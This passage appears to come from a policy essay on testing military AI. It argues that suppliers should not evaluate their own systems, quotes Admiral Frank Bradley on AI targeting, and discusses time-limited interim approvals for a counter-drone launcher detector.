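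They also argue that suppliers should not evaluate their own systems. A company that wants a contract has a strong incentive to test in easy conditions and count doubtful cases as successes, and it can do both without lying. Officials with deployment targets have a similar incentive. A separate tester is useful because its budget and reputation don't depend on a favourable result. Independent testing adds little delay, since an independent team with enough people can run a trial as quickly as the supplier. The cuts to the operational testing office therefore make it harder to test both independently and quickly.

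Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, accepts much of both arguments. He says in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) that he can imagine AI deciding which targets to hit, but that people must be confident that "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

The interim approvals in the counter-drone memorandum are one way to proceed before that confidence is complete. A force could use the launcher detector to search open desert now, collect data there and extend the approval only to conditions in which the detector has passed a test. Soldiers would get some of the benefit months earlier, and the force would hold off on uses that could kill the wrong people. But someone has to withdraw the approval if it reaches its expiry date without new evidence, even if the unit has come to depend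 on the system.
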